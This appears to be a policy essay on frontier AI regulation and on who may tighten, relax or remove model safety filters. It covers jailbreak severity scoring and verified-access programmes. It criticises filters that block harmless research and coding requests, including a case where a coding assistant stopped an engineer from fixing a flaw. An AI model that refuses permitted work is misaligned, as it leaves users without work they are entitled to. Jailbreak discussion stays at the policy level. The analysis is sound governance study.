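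The narrower ceiling won over some critics. The consumer group Public Knowledge now backs the bill, according to the Office of Lori Trahan. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to the preemption and the lack of any route for whistleblowers. The bill was still in its House committees in September.

### The Senate and the White House

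*A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes talks on a stronger law among Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their bill would require developers to design products to try to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

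Such a duty would be regulation by principle, and an official would decide before release whether a developer had met it. This is closer to the ban New York abandoned than to SB 53. It would also shift the burden of delay, which usually falls on the state, to the developer. Under SB 53 a developer releases its model and the state may sue later, whereas a government with power to block release can keep a model from the public while the developer sues.

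The White House has mostly wanted to limit regulation. In November 2025, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A month later, he signed an order aimed at a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The administration followed the order in March 2026 with a framework for Congress to enact, which it defended partly by criticising laws such as the RAISE Act (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*).

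An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, so the president needs Congress to preempt state AI laws, and Congress has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. Jung argues that preemption will therefore require a bipartisan compromise. The FRONTIER Act is such a compromise, since it offers developers a single standard in exchange for audits and federal oversight, whereas a limit on state laws with no federal requirements would offer states nothing.

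### What legislatures do well and badly

Legislatures have the best claim to decide how much danger the public should accept. The people who might die in an attack can vote, but those who aren't customers can't pressure an AI company by cancelling a subscription. Legislators also work largely in public. Anyone can compare the June 2025 and March 2026 versions of the RAISE Act and see that the later one dropped the ban on dangerous releases. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, by contrast, was confidential.

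The usual objection to legislatures setting safeguards is that legislation is slow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic launched, withdrew and relaunched Fable 5, and loosened its filters several times, in less than a third of that time.

This is a very good reason for legislators not to set classifier thresholds, but not a good reason to stop them from setting the harm standard, which doesn't need to change every month. California, New York and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all use a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the past year's progress in AI has not made that number obsolete.

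### Whether a regulator would stay independent

A regulator can hire biologists and security experts, see confidential evidence and revise a rule without waiting for an election. The Under Secretary's yearly review would be much faster than amending a statute, though slower than retraining a classifier. A regulator could also compare several companies' filters, which no single developer can easily do.

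A regulator could be captured, meaning it comes to serve the companies it oversees. Few people outside the leading developers know how their models work, so a regulator may recruit staff from these companies and later lose staff to them. New York's office will also depend on developers for its budget, because the state charges them for the office's costs. The charges are compulsory, so developers can't withhold them to influence the office, but the office would shrink if the industry did. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to demonstrate their independence and Congress's auditors to report on it every year.

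Politicians can capture a regulator too. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary and could issue an emergency order even if the Under Secretary disagreed. After the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic, a developer might fear that a Secretary would declare its model dangerous for reasons unrelated to safety. Written findings and judicial review protect against this better than expertise does, because the Secretary can ignore an expert who works for the department.

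### What states can learn from each other

States can act before Congress does. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025) calls them "regulators of first resort", and Pritzker made the same case when he signed Illinois's SB 315. Capitol News Illinois reported him saying that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. The Illinois law also stops cities in the state from regulating AI, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, and California's law bars recent local rules on catastrophic risk.

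States can also experiment. Illinois will learn what an annual audit costs and whether auditors find anything, and California can then decide whether to require audits too. But such experiments will reveal more about procedure than about safety. A developer generally offers the same model with the same filters in every state, so comparing attacks in states with and without audits would not show whether audits prevent them. The three laws are also so similar that they test few different ideas.

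The similarity of the state laws weakens the main objection to them, that they impose conflicting duties. Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* quotes a supporter who contrasts the bill's uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork". So far the state laws mostly match. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets both New York's and California's deadlines, and one detailed framework could satisfy every state. SB 53 also lets California accept a federal incident report in place of a state one, if the federal standard is equivalent or stricter.

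The objection would be much stronger if states began to regulate the filters themselves. If one state ordered developers to refuse virology questions from unverified users and another forbade them to refuse any student at a public university, no single filter could satisfy both laws. Developers would have to sort users by location, which is easy to disguise, or withdraw from one of the states. Congress would then have good reason to set a single national rule for what a filter may block, but it could do so without ending audits in Illinois.

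## Rules for tightening, relaxing and removing a safeguard

Adopting a safeguard does not settle who may change it. Anthropic's launch filters on Fable 5 lasted about three weeks in cybersecurity and two months in biology before a major revision, so the power to revise a filter can matter more than the power to adopt it.

### Five powers over one safeguard

Suppose a council sets a ten-tonne limit on a weak bridge. It can later tighten the limit to seven tonnes, relax it to twelve, exempt fire engines, or remove it. An engineer who finds a crack should be able to close the bridge that afternoon, but that doesn't mean she should be able to raise the limit just as quickly at a haulage firm's request.

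There is a decent case for giving one body all five powers over an AI filter, because the powers depend on the same knowledge of error rates and affect each other. A developer that needs permission to relax a filter has a reason to adopt a narrower one from the start. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch while expecting to loosen the filter soon. If loosening had required a regulator's approval, the company might have launched with less protection or launched later.

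But these powers carry different risks. A developer loses customers when it tightens a filter and wins them back when it relaxes it, so a second opinion is worth more when the developer relaxes. Exemptions allow favouritism, since a developer could give its biggest customers looser safeguards and refuse them to competitors. Removing a safeguard is harder to reverse than relaxing it, because a developer that retires a classifier may also lose the staff and test sets that supported it.

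Small changes can also add up to a removal that nobody approved. Suppose a regulator must approve any change that raises the share of harmful requests a filter misses by more than one percentage point. A developer could raise that share from 1% to 10% in nine steps without needing approval. The regulator should measure each change from the last version it approved. It should also count exemptions, because exempting nearly everyone who would trigger a filter effectively removes it.

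A workable division of authority would let the developer tighten a filter on its own, grant exemptions under published criteria, and relax the filter after an outside test. If a law or regulator required the filter, the developer would need the agreement of the lawmakers or regulator to remove it.

The division of authority has to be explicit when a developer tightens a filter under pressure. Anthropic built its stricter cybersecurity classifier while the Commerce Department's export controls were in force, and it loosened its cybersecurity filter two months later. Officials could expect a say in loosening the classifier if it was a condition for lifting the controls, but not if it was Anthropic's own choice.

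### Tighten at once, relax only on evidence

Most people would probably demand much more evidence for relaxing a filter than for tightening it. The usual reason is broadly true of the worst cases: a filter that is too lax can allow irreversible harm, while one that is too strict mostly causes delay. But a developer that sets the filter's threshold by comparing the two kinds of harm has already taken that difference into account.

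Suppose evidence in January suggests that the best filter would block 5% of harmless requests instead of 3%, and evidence in February shows that this was wrong. If a developer tightens its filter within a day of the first finding but takes six months to loosen it after the second, the filter will be stricter than the developer's own estimates justify for half a year. The developer might accept this because it distrusts those estimates. The severity of the possible harm is not a further reason, because the estimates already account for it.

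A mistaken tightening is harder to undo than defenders of the asymmetry assume. A developer can easily restore the old classifier, but a strict filter suppresses the evidence that would show it to be too strict. A bank that refuses every applicant from a certain trade never learns how many would have repaid. Similarly, a developer that blocks every virology question sees the questions but not what people would have done with the answers. It can ask experts to review a sample, or give some users looser safeguards and watch what happens, but it has to choose to do so.

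Urgency is a better argument, because a developer can't wait months for a full study when someone has found a working jailbreak. Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it has opened a programme to collect them on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. It also asks users for feedback about harmless questions that its filters block, but it has announced no similar team to monitor that feedback. Urgency justifies a quick first response, but it is irrelevant to how long that response should last.

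A developer gains revenue by relaxing a filter, so others should check its evidence for doing so. Officials have a motive to keep the filter strict, because they lose no sales when it blocks a biologist, and the public will blame them if an attack follows a relaxation they approved. A rule that makes relaxation difficult therefore corrects a developer's bias but makes an official's bias worse.

The main objection to the asymmetry is that it makes safeguards stricter over time and never looser. Suppose a developer receives eight jailbreak reports a year and answers each with a change that blocks another 0.5% of harmless requests. If half the reports are trivial and nobody goes back to check, after a year the filter will block an extra 4% of harmless requests, half of them for no good reason.

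Safeguards ratchet tighter because people notice the harm from a loose safeguard more than the harm from a strict one. If a model helps with an attack, investigators may trace the attack to the model, and newspapers will report it. If a filter delays a vaccine by three months, probably nobody will know. The contrast is not complete, because most harmful requests that get through lead to nothing and go unnoticed, while blocked users do notice the block. But each blocked user sees only their own refusal, and only the developer can see the total, which might be 50,000.

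Policy language can also favor tightening. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals from October 2026, recommends "strengthening rules as capabilities evolve". New capabilities can also be a reason to weaken a rule, for example when free models can already do what a filter blocks, or when defenders have fixed the flaws that attackers would have used.

Safeguards can be relaxed as well as tightened. Anthropic loosened its filters in August, September and November 2026, while customers were pressing it to. A regulator has no customers pressing it to loosen a rule, so the rule is more likely to stay in place after the reasons for it no longer apply.

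The asymmetry is therefore easier to defend if it concerns how quickly a safeguard can be changed rather than how much evidence the change needs. A developer or official could tighten a filter on weak evidence but would then have to justify the change within a few weeks, by the same standard that applies to relaxing it. If they failed, the filter would return to its earlier setting.

### Scoring a jailbreak before tightening

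A rule that allows quick tightening needs some test of which discoveries warrant it. Anthropic noted in June that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. The severity scale that it is drafting with other companies is meant to supply one, using four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
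| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already well known and available online |

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

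The published outline does not explain how to combine the scores, and averaging them would be a mistake. A widely known jailbreak that works on the first try and covers dozens of tasks would score high on three criteria, but it would do almost no additional harm if it yielded only what a free model would provide anyway. Capability gain should therefore come first, and the other three criteria should determine how urgent the response is.

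A jailbreak that only specialists can find scores low on discoverability, but a state's cyber unit employs specialists who could find it. The score can also rise suddenly if somebody publishes the method, so a developer would have to rescore old jailbreaks from time to time.

The four criteria measure danger but not how much a repair would burden honest users. On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass that led to the export controls would score low for capability gain, yet the repair led to more interruptions of routine coding. Once tests showed that the gain was low, officials and the company had reason to ask whether the interruptions were worth it.

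Used this way, the scale could also help to relax filters. Capability gain falls as other models improve, so rescoring each year would identify blocks that no longer withhold anything from attackers. This would work better in cybersecurity than in biology, because nobody can safely build a biological weapon to measure how much a model helped.

### Expiry dates and the burden of proof

When a safeguard has an expiry date, someone has to decide again whether to keep it. The FRONTIER Act would set expiry dates for emergency orders, and a developer could do the same with a safety margin, for instance by letting it lapse after 90 days unless a named manager renews it and gives written reasons.

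A safeguard with an expiry date may lapse while it is still needed because someone was too busy to renew it, or an attacker may wait for that date. A developer can reduce these risks by making only the margin expire, so that a narrower filter remains after a lapse. Managers may also renew the margin every quarter by copying the previous reasons, which would be harder if each renewal had to include new figures on what the margin caught.

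A safeguard can also expire when a condition is met instead of on a set date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document on legal compliance, provides for conditions that show when safeguards have become too weak, but not when they have become too strict. When the company accepts the risk of deploying a model, it records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". A similar record for overly strict safeguards could specify that a block on a task ends once two freely available models can perform it.

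When the evidence is thin, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A filter will nearly always survive if its critics have the burden, because only the developer has the data they would need. But if its defenders have it, they may lose a filter that works, since they cannot point to attacks that it prevented. It seems fairer to assign the burden according to the restriction's age and purpose. Anyone who adds a new margin should have to justify it after the first few weeks. The core protection against mass-casualty weapons should stay unless those who want to remove it can show that it is no longer needed or that a replacement works as well, much as the Supreme Court required of substitutes for the Miranda warnings.

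A developer can meet part of this burden with a few hundred test requests. If a narrower filter catches all of 300 harmful requests, chosen at random from the kinds that matter, the developer can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such requests. If the filter catches all of only 30, the developer can be equally confident only that it misses fewer than about 10%. Choosing test requests that resemble what attackers will send is harder than running the test.

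### Published reasons and outside tests

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. According to the study, without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

OpenAI published a change log when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revision removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers. OpenAI explained that persuasion risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and that other policies, including a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, would address them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that the change made previously mandatory testing for disinformation voluntary. Publishing the reason did not end the dispute, but it let critics contest a specific point, whether manipulating an election could count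 as severe harm.

Reasons for changing a safeguard are more convincing if someone independent has tested them. Anthropic has promised to let the US government test the safeguards on some new models before release, and to share new safeguards that it builds in response to significant jailbreaks. As worded, neither promise clearly covers loosening the filter on a model already in use, as Anthropic did with its biology filter in August. An outside check would be most useful in such cases, because the developer benefits commercially from the change.

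In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Before it relaxes a safeguard, a developer could ask such assessors to run the old and new filters on the same secret set of harmful and harmless requests. This might take days for a small change, so delay is a weak objection unless the existing filter is doing serious damage.

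### When a rival releases a model without safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported criticism of the shorter version in OpenAI's announcement, which said that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements". The full clause also requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that adjusting "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

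Whether a rival's behaviour can justify relaxing a safeguard depends on what the harm standard forbids. If a developer must never give serious help to someone building a weapon, the rival's behaviour is irrelevant, just as a chemist may not sell poison to a murderer even if the shop next door would. If the standard forbids only help that people cannot get elsewhere, the rival's behaviour matters a great deal.

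In the earlier invented example, a wide filter was better if answering a harmful request did 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, and a narrow filter was better if the ratio was 1,000. If nine in ten blocked attackers would use the rival's model instead, blocking would prevent only a tenth of the harm. The ratio would fall from 10,000 to 1,000, making the narrow filter the better choice. Having no filter would still be much worse than the narrow one.

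But honest users can switch to the rival too. If nine in ten would get their answer there, blocking them does a tenth as much harm, the ratio returns to 10,000, and the wide filter is best after all. A rival's weaker safeguards therefore justify a looser filter only if attackers switch more readily than honest users, and OpenAI's conditions do not include this requirement.

Once a rival publishes a model's weights, the dangerous help is permanently available, whereas a rival running a badly filtered service may soon fix the filter, or a government may force it to. The clause treats the two cases alike and has no provision for restoring OpenAI's safeguards after the rival has fixed its own.

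This omission could keep safeguards weak across a whole industry. Suppose two careful developers loosen their filters because a third is careless, and the third then reforms. Each of the first two can argue that tightening its own filters would achieve little while the other stays lax. The promise to remain "more protective" doesn't prevent this, because it only requires a developer to be more protective than the worst one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warned that measuring risk against competitors could let developers collectively weaken their standards.

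OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models, when it judges whether any set of safeguards is sufficient. A competitor's weak filter could therefore influence that judgment without OpenAI invoking the clause that requires a public acknowledgement.

The clause is better than having no conditions, because even without it a company under pressure would be tempted to loosen its filters quietly. It would be stronger if an outsider had to confirm the claim about overall risk and if the adjustment ended when the rival's lapse did. Anthropic requires its board and Trust to approve such arguments, which at least takes the decision away from the executives who made them. OpenAI could make similar changes in the new version of the framework that eWeek reported it was preparing.

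### Who qualifies for looser safeguards

Verified access lets a developer keep a strict filter for the public while allowing vetted users to do some of the work it blocks. In 2025 Anthropic vetted users by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate and followed the rules, and how well it protected information. It now has a formal scheme for security work, described on the help page for its *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red.

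| Tier | Who may apply | Main requirements | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Photo ID, possibly a live selfie, business details for organisations, a description of the work | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also background checks and proof of expertise, such as an accreditation | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests |
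| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems, and a review in collaboration with the US government | Testing systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | OpenAI's review of the organisation and its planned work | Fewer refusals on the strongest models, access to specialised cyber models |

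Some of these demands have little to do with an applicant's intentions. A verified account is worth stealing, so the developers require strong login security. Anthropic requires organisations to replace, at least every seven days, the keys their software uses to reach its models. It also retains participants' data to check for misuse.

The engineer whom Claude Code stopped from fixing a flaw complained about the wait and the loss of privacy, but the burden is lighter for some customers. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. Anthropic also tells users they do not need Defense Access to patch known issues, which is close to what the engineer was trying to do. A developer should correct that kind of block in the filter itself, since an exemption would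 make thousands of people prove who they are to get around the developer's mistake.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes still exclude several groups of honest users. Independent researchers can't apply for the tiers that cover writing exploits, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. Anthropic rejects digital identity documents and photocopies, which excludes anyone without a physical identity document. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Neither programme yet covers security products whose customers can prompt the model directly.

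Individuals also get less from the exemption they can obtain. In September, OpenAI planned to give a group of testers access to its Astra model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and then extend it to Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI's help page, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra still has its standard safeguards under Blue. A staged release gives the developer evidence from a small group before it relaxes safeguards for a larger one, so the delay is useful if the later stages arrive.

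A promised exemption should not count as a reason for a strict filter until people can use it. In August, Anthropic defended blocking professional biology research partly by promising researchers trusted access. Its Life Sciences Verification Program was still invitation-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), so most professional biologists had neither the model nor a way to apply for it. Researchers can now apply, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page offers the model to vetted organisations. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls.

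Institutional standing is itself a proxy for honest intent. Checking it may let through a malicious employee of a respected laboratory, and it excludes honest biologists who are between jobs. The check still makes misuse harder, because it creates a record with the person's name, and few attackers can show that they have an accredited employer.

The government's role also needs scrutiny. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with US officials, and it developed its biology access programme in partnership with the government. Officials may know of threats that the company does not. But a government that once excluded Anthropic over a contract dispute could also advise against an applicant it merely dislikes, and a rejected foreign hospital or university might never find out why. Published criteria and written reasons for rejections would make it harder to turn applicants away on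 such grounds.

### Appeals for blocked users

An appeal requires a reviewer other than the original decision-maker, and an applicant who knows the reasons for the decision. The current programmes offer less than this. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, and it may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks, although users can report a defensive request that Daybreak blocks unexpectedly.

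OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users. It apologised and told them to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI could reasonably suspend accounts it had not checked properly, but honest users lost access because of OpenAI's mistake. A fair process would have given them a quick decision from a person who could restore their access.

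Explaining every refusal in detail would teach attackers what to change, and no company could have a person review millions of blocked requests. Developers could instead allow appeals about categories of requests. For example, a society of vaccine researchers might submit 200 ordinary questions that the filter blocks and ask an independent panel whether the block is justified. The panel could see the developer's confidential evidence and publish only its decision. Such appeals would also give developers and regulators evidence of excessive strictness, which they otherwise rarely see.
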